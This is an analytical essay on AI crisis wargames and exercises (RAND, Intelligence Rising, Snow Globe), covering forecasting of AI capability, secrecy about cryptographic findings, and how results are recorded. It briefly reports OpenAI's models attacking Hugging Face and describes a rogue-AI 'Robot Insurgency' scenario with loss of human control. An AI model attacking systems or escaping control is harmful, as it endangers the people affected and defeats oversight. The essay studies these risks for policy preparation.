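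People who use these systems see more promise in them. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes joint work by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves the intelligence agencies. In April 2025, six people worked out a response to a fictional crisis with the help of AI assistants with characters such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Strategist. The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four of the six answered the survey, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number.

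Brennan and colleagues argue that intelligence officers need somewhere safe to learn how to work with AI, and that a game lets them make mistakes without serious consequences. They count hallucination, a model's tendency to make up plausible falsehoods, as an advantage because a game about fictional countries needs invented details. This is persuasive for practice and for generating ideas, since people can check a suggestion afterwards, as Schelling's colleagues could check the kerosene. Hallucination is more worrying in an umpire, because the players have to accept what it invents as fact. All the respondents said that their assistant seemed accurate, but plausible falsehoods would have seemed accurate to them too.

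Testing how officers work with an AI assistant is close to the use Matlin recommends, so there is less disagreement here than first appears. The remaining dispute is with CSIS, which wants AI opponents to help evaluate laws, and with anyone who would use automated runs to anticipate how a crisis will unfold.

League and Dawson make the best general argument for the technology, that AI players should be compared with human players, not with perfection. Human umpires are also biased and often can't explain their rulings. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising disagreed about how to judge the safety of an advanced AI system, and nobody can replay one of their games and change only the facilitator. With a model, an organiser can publish the instructions, rerun the same move and replace the umpire.

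Panda and Reddie reply that a game between models provides data about models, and treating it as evidence about human conflict is a category error. They would use AI to write scenarios, answer players' questions, help umpires judge unusual moves and analyse notes. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) goes further and argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions wouldn't capture how odd people are. League and Dawson accept that model-only games mostly show how models behave, but they expect people and AI to make future decisions together. If a president's advisers consult a model during a crisis, a realistic game should give the players one too.

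### A thousand runs of one model

League and Dawson compare repeated runs of a model to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. A hundred weighings give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose real governments would escalate in 40 per cent of crises like the one in the game, but a particular model escalates in 70 per cent. A thousand runs of that model would give a 95 per cent interval of about 67 to 73 per cent, which excludes the true rate. The earlier interval for six human groups, 36 to over 99 per cent, is much wider but includes the true rate.

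The formula for players in the same group shows how little extra runs of one model add. It divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is now the number of runs per model and r measures how much more alike runs of the same model are than runs of different models. If r is 0.2 (an invented value), the divisor for a thousand runs of one model is 200.8, so they provide about as much information as five independent results. Ten thousand runs would still provide only about as much as five. A hundred runs of each of ten models would provide about as much as 48, but this assumes the models are unrelated, and many of them learned from much of the same text.

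All of this concerns how well the runs represent language models in general, but even a perfect sample of models wouldn't represent governments, which have elections, rival ministries and leaders with grudges. Only a comparison with something outside the models, such as human groups who have played the same scenario, can show how much the models bias the results. Historical cases can also help, if the model isn't just reciting what happened.

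Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two briefings, because a bias that affects both equally cancels out. If a model escalates 30 percentage points too often whether or not China's lead is permanent, the difference between the two briefings is still correct. But the bias may differ between briefings. In the Taiwan Strait game, GPT-3.5 responded to how well the weapon's crew was trained, while the experts showed no detectable response.

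An organiser with access to only a few dozen officials could first run a scenario several hundred times with several language models. These runs would expose broken rules, missing information and briefings that push every player towards the same choice. They could also help the organiser choose which two versions of the briefing to compare. The officials would then play those two versions, and the organiser would report only their decisions as evidence of what officials do.

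## Where speed and secrecy make the assumptions fail

The designer has to decide how capable AI is, how fast it improves and how long people take to respond, whether the players are officials or language models. Assumptions about AI can be out of date before the organisers finish their runs, while those about ports or tanks stay roughly right for years. Developers also keep some of the relevant facts secret.

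### A world that stands still

RAND's crisis exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. Smith and colleagues tell players that even known weaknesses in computer systems will be about as serious as they are now. This saves a lot of briefing time, but it means that AI advances only where the scenario needs it to.

The pace of AI progress is usually measured by the time horizon, the length of software task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In January, METR (2026), a Berkeley research group that tests AI models, estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Its older set of tasks had given 165 days, so the estimate depends somewhat on the test. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people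 need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

Four months is a convenient round number close to the January estimate. Over RAND's 12 to 18 months, it means three to four and a half doublings, or growth of eight to 23 times. Other doubling times give very different results:

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | In 18 months | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months | 3 times | 5 times | 8 times |
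| 131 days | 7 times | 18 times | 48 times |
| Four months | 8 times | 23 times | 64 times |
| Two months | 64 times | 512 times | 4,096 times |

The extreme rows are guesses, but people have reasons for both. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated Anthropic this autumn and found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI improved much more slowly from June to October than such trends predict.

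When a scenario holds the rest of the world fixed, players face questions that nobody in the room can answer. Players in Cyber Surprise, for instance, didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed. In Robot Insurgency, many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, and some suggested quickly partnering with AI companies, whose tools might be better than the government's. Whether that would help depends on how good those tools are by the time of the crisis. The scenario strengthens the attacker but leaves the defence as it is today, which may partly explain why players felt so helpless.

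A designer can tell players what American models can do on the date of the crisis by adding a page to the briefing. This might take ten minutes of a two-hour meeting, and some players will dispute the forecast. A quicker option is to set the crisis next month, which requires no forecast but limits the rival to abilities it might already have in secret.

### Two years in one turn

Each turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in one turn. A government team gets two policy actions per turn, or one a year, so the time horizon grows eightfold between actions.

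Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that states will constantly be catching up with the last generation of AI unless they regulate the pace of progress or invest in anticipating it. This may be true of real governments, but a team that can act only once a year would fall behind even if its players were unusually far-sighted. The facilitators could give some government teams more actions per turn to find out how much of the delay comes from the players.

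A 64-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is also a bigger advance from some starting points than from others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks hardly got harder for AI as their length rose from two to 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 30 seconds to 32 minutes is therefore a smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 32 hours, although both are 64-fold increases. A designer who moves the technology forward by the same multiple each turn will probably make some turns too dull and others too dramatic.

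Shorter turns would help, but the game would take longer to play. A four-turn game that covers eight years would need 24 turns of four months each. That would take three full working days at an hour per turn, and cutting turns to ten minutes would leave teams barely able to negotiate. The AI Futures Project keeps its rounds short, but its games cover too little time for anyone to build a chip factory. A facilitator could also start with long turns and shorten them as AI progress speeds up, although players may then guess from a shorter turn that something important is about to happen.

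### What the rival can do

An umpire has to decide what the rival's system can do, often from a sentence or two in the scenario. Even people with full access to a real system find this difficult. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, that interval spans about 15 months of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the gap between the United States and China. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so the testers had little basis for setting an upper limit. The problem has since worsened, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

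Developers may not understand their own progress either. METR's evaluators had deep access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but both they and Anthropic's own researchers were still very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Outsiders can't check for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

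A single figure for the rival's capability would be misleading even if it were accurate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of the company's agents at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also recently proposed a measure for comparing developers that covers only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz saw little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A spy who had stolen only those numbers could have reported that OpenAI was making no progress, because most of the progress between the two models came from later training.

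### The release of DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with OpenAI's o1. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) describes it as a shock to American policymakers, who had assumed that China couldn't produce globally competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers weren't shocked. They had been able to follow China's progress in papers, patents and commercial activity, but officials didn't talk to them often enough.

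Investors, by contrast, wiped nearly $600 billion off the value of the American chipmaker Nvidia on 27 January, largely because they feared that developers would soon need far fewer chips.

The officials had been wrong about Chinese engineers. Export controls had denied them the best chips, so they tailored their software closely to the chips they had. The technique was decades old but had become less common as computing power got cheaper. The investors' fear also now looks mistaken. Almost two years later, a lack of advanced chips has reportedly delayed at least one Chinese developer's releases, and the best Chinese models are still three to nine months behind.

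Release dates made it easy to misjudge how far DeepSeek was behind OpenAI in January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month, and OpenAI had released o1 in December 2024, only a month earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI presumably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before it launched o1.

In a game designed in December 2024, the Chinese team might have proposed to make up for weak chips with better software. The umpire would probably have assumed, as most people did, that this wouldn't work, and ruled that the attempt failed. A month later, the same umpire might have let the Chinese team do almost anything. The organiser could have avoided the first mistake by phoning a few researchers who followed Chinese work.

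Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend a more thorough exercise in which scientists and engineers take the competitor's place and work out what they could build under the same constraints. This would give an umpire much better information, but few people understand both the science and how Chinese laboratories work. The exercise would also have to be run as a separate project before the game.

### Weaknesses that outsiders could not see

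On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the American government. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

Outsiders had already been guessing at the secret for ten days. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written on 25 November that developers were almost certainly withholding such discoveries. Then, on 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematics behind two newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies later said that the withheld weaknesses had nothing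 to do with these papers, though a reader could easily have taken the papers for the secret. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found the new lattice attack far short of breaking either standard.

The official warnings could be read in different ways. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. According to DT Next's *American tech giants release rare joint statement*, the NSA and two other agencies said on the same day that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says the companies appear to be continuing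 it.

Published research would not have settled the matter. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so an umpire who relied on those results would have ruled in November that AI couldn't yet threaten the encryption people depend on.

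On the evening of 2 December, an adviser in Beijing knew that the US government wanted the encryption on important systems changed quickly and that American companies had found something. The adviser didn't know what it was, whether the Americans could already use it, or whether a Chinese developer had found it too. Two companies had made their discoveries independently, so a third might well do the same.

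A designer could turn this evening into a good scenario, with China as the side that has to respond. The government had to tell thousands of organisations to act, and its warning alerted every foreign intelligence service that there was something to find. A common flaw in game rules is that they let the American team protect its systems in secret, so the rival learns nothing.

### Hidden levels, jumps and false reports

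The facilitator could build this ignorance into a game by drawing a sealed card before each run. The card might show that the rival's breakthrough is a boast, that the rival has caught up, or that it is a year ahead. Neither team would see the card. The American team would see only reports about the rival's system, and the rival team would see only its own imperfect test results, such as a time horizon estimated at 12 hours that could be anywhere from five to 66.

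Using three cards makes more work for the umpire, who needs rules for three systems, and for the briefer, who has to answer questions without revealing which system is real. It also means that six runs would produce only two per card, which is enough to find new problems but not to compare responses.

Random jumps in AI ability make the timing of a breakthrough unpredictable. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before American intelligence expected, and a game in which AI advances on schedule can't reproduce that kind of surprise. If each turn has a one in six chance of a jump, a two-turn exercise will include one about 31 per cent of the time. Most groups will therefore never see a jump, and the organiser can't easily compare them with those that do, so it is better to decide beforehand which runs will have one. A deck of cards could also determine which ability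 improves, but it can contain only surprises the designer has thought of.

Intelligence about a rival can be wrong. American intelligence agencies judged in 2002 that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but American forces found no evidence of them after the invasion. Suppose players see a 20 per cent chance that the rival has made a breakthrough. A report of a breakthrough arrives 80 per cent of the time if there has been one and 20 per cent of the time if there hasn't. One report raises the chance to 50 per cent, and a second, independent report raises it to 80 per cent. But if both reports come from the same rumour, the second adds nothing. An organiser could give a group two reports like these and see whether anyone asks where they came from.

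Players who discover that a briefing was false may spend the rest of the session looking for tricks. The facilitator can reduce this by telling players at the start roughly how reliable their sources are. Some of the false reports should be reassuring. Otherwise players will learn to ignore every alarm, and American officials were wrong before R1 because they were too comfortable.

### What players mean by AGI

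In Two Moonshots, players with different definitions of AGI could give opposite advice after the same briefing. Similarly, Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasters who compare timelines are often talking about different milestones. One may mean AI that can fully automate AI research, while another may mean AI that can do every task people do on a computer.

Precise numbers can still mislead players. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR results showing that GPT-5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of two hours and 17 minutes, but an 80 per cent chance only if the task was no longer than 25 minutes. A player who hears that the rival's system "can do two-hour tasks" might imagine a reliable employee, when the system fails about half of them.

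A real example is the test in Anthropic's safety policy of whether automated research has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. According to Naam, Anthropic says it will do so soon. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that either could be right. Even if the people playing Anthropic's leaders agreed on the definition, they would still have to decide whether their own commitments applied yet.

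A designer could define AGI by a test, such as completing 80 per cent of the computer tasks that take a skilled person a month. The players would then argue about evidence, which an intelligence agency can at least look for. But a real committee would probably not have an agreed definition, so the game would leave out a disagreement that officials need to prepare for.

The organiser could also leave the definition open and, before the briefing, give the players five minutes to write down what they expect AGI to be able to do six months after it arrives. If the players who favour a crash programme all expect superhuman abilities within weeks, the organiser can explain their advice much better in the after-action report.

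### Meetings that take days

AI research can advance a lot in the week between the two turns of Robot Insurgency. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed its research on HAWK in about 60 hours. At that rate, a single copy could finish almost three such projects in a week, and a developer can run many copies.

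People react more slowly, even to trouble caused by their own systems. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In most exercises, scenario time stops while the players talk. They can spend 20 minutes discussing who carried out an attack, and nothing gets worse until the facilitator begins the next turn. The only consequences of waiting for evidence are those the designer has written into the second briefing.

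The facilitator could instead let ten minutes of discussion stand for six hours and read out new events as they happen. A one-hour meeting would then cover a day and a half. The faster pace leaves players less time to explain their reasoning, which is what RAND's notetakers most want to record, and it favours whoever talks fastest. It may also change the advice, because Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks made players lean towards more aggressive responses. A stream of bad news could easily push a group into a decision it would have rejected in a calmer meeting.

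Organisers could also have players decide before the crisis what others may do without asking them. Players might allow a network operator to disconnect a data centre immediately, but not to attack a foreign one. The organiser could then test whether these rules would have stopped the simulated attack in time. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted something similar when they asked for ways to shut down dangerous machines selectively. Some suggested building the switches into the machines in case an attacker had taken over the software.

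Other parts of a crisis remain slow. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to replace their vulnerable cryptography by the first half of 2027. MeriTalk describes a June memo that gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 for the remaining systems. A game therefore needs to make repairs take much longer than discoveries. If everything happens within hours, players will think they can fix the country's computers in days.

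### How one published scenario has aged

*AI 2027*, first published in April 2025, is a good scenario to check against events because it contains so many numbers. It also matters for games, since the AI Futures Project's own exercise follows its pace. By late 2026 it had been too fast in some respects and too slow in at least one:

| What *AI 2027* assumed | What had happened |
|---|---|
| AI agents score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | About 75 per cent in the summer of 2025 |
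| AI can complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026 | One estimate based on test scores is 30 to 40 hours |
| AI roughly doubles the overall pace of AI progress in spring 2027 | METR found about this speed-up at Anthropic by October 2026 |
| China begins to pool its leading developers in mid-2026 | Moonshot and Z.ai still release competing models |
| Developers' best internal models pull ahead of what the public knows | OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find weaknesses that they then kept secret |

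The programming score comes from a comment by Aaron Staley in tdo's discussion thread, and the task lengths come from Naam. The comparison looks even worse for the scenario when AI is judged on real work. Naam finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, respectively 41 and 33 times shorter than one would expect from test scores.

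Part of that difference may arise because METR's tests measure how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, test scores would still be too optimistic by a factor of three or four. With a four-month doubling time, that is seven or eight months of progress, which would be a small error in a history of the century but is a serious one in a crisis game.

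The research speed-up is the most important surprise and the least certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that making algorithms improve four times as fast would only double overall progress, because half of progress comes from more computing power. METR's estimate for Anthropic reached that level about five months ahead of the story. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI.

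Delaying the whole scenario can't correct these errors. Moving every event back a year would bring the task lengths closer to reality but make the research speed-up even later. The designer needs separate settings for how long AI can work alone, how much it speeds up research, and how closely Chinese developers cooperate. Each added setting is another decision the designer may have to defend to sceptical players.

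### Playing the same decision several times

The most useful fix is for the facilitator to change one fact after a group has made its recommendation, then ask the group to reconsider. This way, nobody has to guess which technical assumption is right. For example, the group might decide whether to sabotage a Chinese system that is two months ahead, then decide again assuming the lead is permanent, and a third time assuming the system can't do what the reports claim.

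If the advice stays the same, the missing fact matters little to that group's decision, and its members can stop arguing about it. If the advice changes, the organisers know what an intelligence agency should try to find out first. In the earlier calculation, sabotage became worthwhile when the chance of lasting dominance rose above 40 per cent. A facilitator could raise that chance step by step to find out where a real group changes its mind.

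Replays also need fewer groups. Suppose again that 40 per cent of groups escalate when they think the rival's lead is temporary and 80 per cent when they think it is permanent, and that no group changes in the other direction. Then 40 per cent of groups will change their answer. If each change were equally likely to go either way, six changes would all go the same way about 3 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). With 19 groups, an organiser has a more than 80 per cent chance of seeing at least six changes. Using separate groups for the two versions would take 46 groups.

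However, players can see which fact has changed, so some may guess that the organiser expects a different answer, while others will stick to their first answer to seem consistent. The organiser should therefore vary the order of the versions and report first answers separately, since only these are unaffected by earlier parts of the session. Two 20-minute replays would also take up a third of RAND's two hours.

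Testing every combination of conditions with human players is impractical. Three capability levels, true or false intelligence, and a slow or fast clock make 12 versions. Running each version 23 times would take 276 runs, or 3,312 players in groups of 12. An organiser would have to leave most of the versions to language models. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that AI can rerun a wargame in minutes.

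### When confusion is a finding

Real officials will be confused too, which is a good argument against some of these repairs. The main finding of Robot Insurgency came from players' uncertainty about who had attacked. The cryptography case was at least as muddled as most games. Elon Musk warned the public about it on 3 December and said on 4 December that there was "no immediate risk". If a designer had cleared up every technical question beforehand, players would have practised for a much easier crisis than the real one.

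But a cabinet and the public are confused about different things. In the cryptography case, the companies had told the government about the weaknesses before anyone else, so the wildest guesses came from people who would not have been at a cabinet meeting. A player who asks what the best American models can do may get no answer because the designer never wrote one. A real National Security Advisor could phone the developers and have an answer by the evening, although METR's experience at Anthropic suggests it would be vague.

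RAND's notetakers could distinguish realistic uncertainty from gaps in the briefing by recording, for each question that stalled the group, whether a real official could have got an answer in time and from whom. Nobody would probably know the goals of a rogue AI that doesn't communicate, so confusion about them is a finding. If the group was stuck because it didn't know what American models could do, the designer should add that information to the briefing.

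## Recording, judging and using the results

After a session, the organisers have their notes, their memories, and perhaps some survey answers. They have to turn hours of argument into a few findings, and readers rarely see the material behind those findings.

### What the notetakers write down

Each of RAND's crisis exercises has a notetaker whose only job is to record the discussion. According to Smith and colleagues, analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from every run of a scenario to identify key issues, capabilities and playbooks.

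Fixed categories like these make runs easier to compare, but they mostly cover what is missing. If a group decided that the government's existing emergency powers were good enough, the notetaker would have no obvious place to record it. RAND could easily fix this by adding a category for existing plans and capabilities that players relied on.

To compare decisions, an organiser also has to code them, which means sorting each one into a category such as "escalates" or "waits" according to written rules. This can be difficult because in one afternoon a committee may both order a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre and offer Beijing talks. Two analysts should therefore code the same notes separately and report how often they agree.

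The raw rate of agreement can be flattering. Suppose that two analysts code 40 decisions, that each labels 28 of them as escalation, and that they agree on 32, or 80 per cent. If both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed about 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A standard measure called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

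The analysts reached only about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Each would report 28 escalations, but only 24 decisions would appear in both reports.

Girven calls RAND's runs a "growing empirical base" and says they reveal, among other things, how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. To show that, RAND would need a standard for judging decisions and a comparison between slower and faster versions of a crisis. Its notes are much better evidence of what players argued about.

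In a debriefing, players can explain reasons they kept to themselves during the game. Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* quotes Becca Wasser, head of the gaming lab at CNAS, as saying that participants take different lessons from the same game. Organisers can record these different lessons by asking everyone to write down their main one before anyone speaks. Otherwise the group may settle on whatever the most senior person says first.

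### Games reconstructed from memory

The Intelligence Rising study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied mostly on facilitators' memories and had forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The forms were for describing the early, middle, late and final stages of a game and ranking the prominence of 11 themes, such as espionage and military threats. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client.

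Because 26 of the 43 games have no form, it is hard to say how common any event was. If, for example, ten of the 17 forms had mentioned an attack by the runner-up, the true share of games with one could be anywhere from 23 per cent (10 of 43) to 84 per cent (36 of 43), depending on what happened in the other 26. The facilitators' memories narrow this range, but people probably remember a nuclear strike better than an uneventful treaty.

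The researchers could have checked how reliable those memories were by comparing two facilitators' accounts of the same game. The three facilitators led 20, 19 and 15 games, 54 in total, so as many as 11 of the 43 games had two facilitators. If the two disagreed about who attacked first, readers would know to be careful with the other recollections.

The facilitators also said what decision-makers need to hear about the role and impact of AI over the next ten years. That question goes well beyond what happened in the games, and an expert could answer it without having run one. The answers may be sensible, but readers can't easily tell which ones came from watching players and which the facilitators already believed.

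RAND's notes are clearly the better record, but the organisers who write a scenario still decide what the discussion of it meant. An outside analyst who hadn't seen the scenario's objectives could write a separate list of findings from the same notes in a few days. Comparing the two lists would show how much the findings depend on who reads the notes.

### Who benefits from the result

The most thorough official review of these problems is *Defense Analysis* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials and contractors told the auditors that a designer can build a game around a foregone conclusion or skew it with unrealistic assumptions. Teams inside the military may avoid results that would embarrass the sponsor, the office that requested the game. Contractors have a reason to please the sponsor because they want the next contract.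 One military command suspected that an aerospace company had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling.

The Naval War College and the Marine Corps' wargaming laboratory told GAO that they can resist such pressure because their wargamers aren't in the same chain of command as the sponsors. CNAS's *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022) argued that many games led to reports based on bad data and influenced by institutional and personal bias, and proposed a central body for the whole Pentagon. A central body would make games easier to compare, though it would still work for the Pentagon's leaders.

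Organisers of AI exercises also have interests, though they usually have no weapons to sell. Smith and colleagues disclose that their work drew on RAND's own income and on gifts from supporters including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings, which can be true even if funding affects which scenarios researchers choose. The Robot Insurgency team deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI because people often describe the potential harm as very large. A team funded by chip exporters might have written a scenario in which export controls backfire.

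Revising a scenario between runs, as the Robot Insurgency team did, can also affect the findings. If an organiser notices that the first group worried about attribution and rewrites the briefing to emphasise it, later groups will probably worry about it more. Publishing a dated list of changes with the results would let readers check for this.

Readers also need to know about the games that nobody wrote up. The Pentagon set up a repository for wargame summaries after 2015, but most organisations don't have to use it, and several officials told GAO they hadn't known it existed. GAO made ten recommendations in 2023 and now lists three as carried out, all about training and qualifications for wargamers. As of December 2025, the Pentagon had provided no update on the recommendations about sharing data and assessing outside providers.

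AI exercises have a similar gap. RAND has run hundreds of simulations about AGI, but six of its *Infinite Potential* reports together cover at most 70 runs. RAND may need time to write up the rest. But if it first published the scenarios that produced the liveliest discussions, the public record would make AI crises look more contentious than the full set of games does.

### Three European governments

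The exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had unusually senior players. RAND ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each session had 15 to 20 players, who had to respond to the criminal misuse of FlowGPT, the fictional government-backed model.

Players spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They found it awkward to act against a company the state had publicly supported, because this meant admitting their own failure. They had to rely on the developer for information about the model's risks, and negotiations with other countries were too slow to help during the crisis.

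Officials wanted thresholds, agreed in advance, for when an AI incident becomes a national emergency. They also wanted the government to be able to evaluate AI models itself. The second request matches the work of one of the organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government. That doesn't make the request wrong, and RAND's economic games led to a similar recommendation. But the scenario gave ministers no trustworthy way to assess the model, so officials were very likely to ask for one.

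RAND reports what the three sessions had in common but not how they differed, and the differences could be among the most interesting results. For example, French officials might have been more reluctant than Dutch ones to act against a national champion, because France is home to Mistral, a leading European AI developer. One session per country couldn't establish such a difference, but reporting any sign of one would give the organisers something to look for next time.

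The request for thresholds would be fairly easy to test. Half of the groups in a new series could start with an agreed rule, such as declaring an emergency if AI-enabled attacks disable three hospitals within a day. If those groups spent less time on definitions than the others, the rule would have helped with the problem the officials described. The organisers should include a run with a serious attack that stays below the threshold, because a government with a rule may wait too long for it to apply.

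### A workshop in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met for a day in Ottawa to discuss what advanced AI could mean for national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports the results.

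The group considered five scenarios for 2030, three of which involved superintelligence. In one of those three, several countries or companies have superintelligent systems they can control, and competition between them could lead to a war fought at machine speed. Participants discussed the scenarios, which the organisers had described in a background paper sent out beforehand, but nobody played a rival.

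The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. The organisers came close to assuming this conclusion when they chose scenarios to illustrate neglected risks. Much of the published text describes those scenarios and comes from the background paper, while an appendix summarises what people said on the day. The hosts could have checked whether the workshop changed anyone's mind by asking participants how likely superintelligence was by 2030, once before they read the paper and once after the discussion.

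It is also hard to tell where some of the recommendations came from. One is that governments consider protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", to reduce the risk of sudden escalation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list it among the recommendations that participants raised, with a footnote to "Superintelligence Strategy", which had come out the same month. A participant may have read that paper, or the organisers may have noticed the similarity later. The difference matters because a proposal that officials reach by working through a crisis is better evidence of what they would consider than one they have just read about.

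The hosts used the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Intelligence officials would probably not have spoken freely otherwise. The organisers also invited participants to comment on a draft, which can correct mistakes but also lets a cautious department ask for softer wording. The organisers could help readers judge the recommendations, without identifying speakers, by marking whether each one came from the discussion, the background paper or later reading.

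Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their work a starting point and don't claim it is authoritative. As a starting point, it is a useful collection of problems for a government to study.

### What changed afterwards

No government seems to have publicly traced a policy, plan or budget to one of these AI exercises. The European results list what officials wanted, and it is unclear whether Canada has changed anything because of the Ottawa workshop. Jake Sullivan's sessions in the White House may have affected American policy, but the details are classified.

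Military wargames have a better documented record, though it is still difficult to interpret. The Space Force credits the Schriever Wargames, a series that began in 2001, with influencing the National Space Policy and the creation of joint space centres. The Marine Corps based a major reorganisation, Force Design 2030, on wargames, exercises, experiments and other analysis. In both cases the organisation that holds the games also credits them, and nobody can easily separate their effect from other influences. Five years after Pentagon leaders began promoting wargames in 2015, a wargaming practitioner wrote in War on the Rocks that it was still unknown whether the department's games were working.

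Officials told GAO that a single wargame shouldn't justify any major decision. A government that follows this advice will rarely leave a document showing that one game changed its policy. The lack of such documents is therefore only weak evidence that AI exercises have no effect.

Organisers could look for effects more directly. RAND's European players noted, for example, that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to demand more information from developers. Before the next exercise, organisers could ask each ministry for its standard AI contract and any planned changes. A year later, they could check whether the contract included a new disclosure clause and whether the people who drafted it had attended the exercise. They would also need to check similar ministries that hadn't taken part, because a real cyberattack in the meantime could have led all of them to rewrite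 their contracts.

Effects on the players should be easier to measure, but little has been published. Avin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that preliminary findings were promising for using Intelligence Rising in training. Five years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described a formal evaluation as forthcoming. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from the Cambridge research centre where the game began, mentions surveys before and after play, as well as publications to come. No results from those surveys seem to be public yet.

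Even good survey results would need careful reading, because one stated purpose of the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams. Players could find the risks more plausible afterwards, as the designers intended, without their beliefs becoming more accurate. A better survey would also include questions with known answers, such as which chips current export rules cover, so that the organisers could tell learning from persuasion.

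### Whether race games teach people to race

Some people worry that officials who repeatedly play games about a race will come to expect one and act accordingly. Axios reports a related concern, that treating AI development as a race could push developers towards dangerous choices. Organisers answer that their games reveal those dangers. For instance, it is useful for a regulator to have seen that companies in Intelligence Rising tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally.

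Both sides could be right, because a game can convince players both that a race is dangerous and that it is coming anyway. This combination is a problem in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model of two racing countries. In the earlier example with a large shared danger (c = 25), a country should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 64 per cent likely to be careful too.

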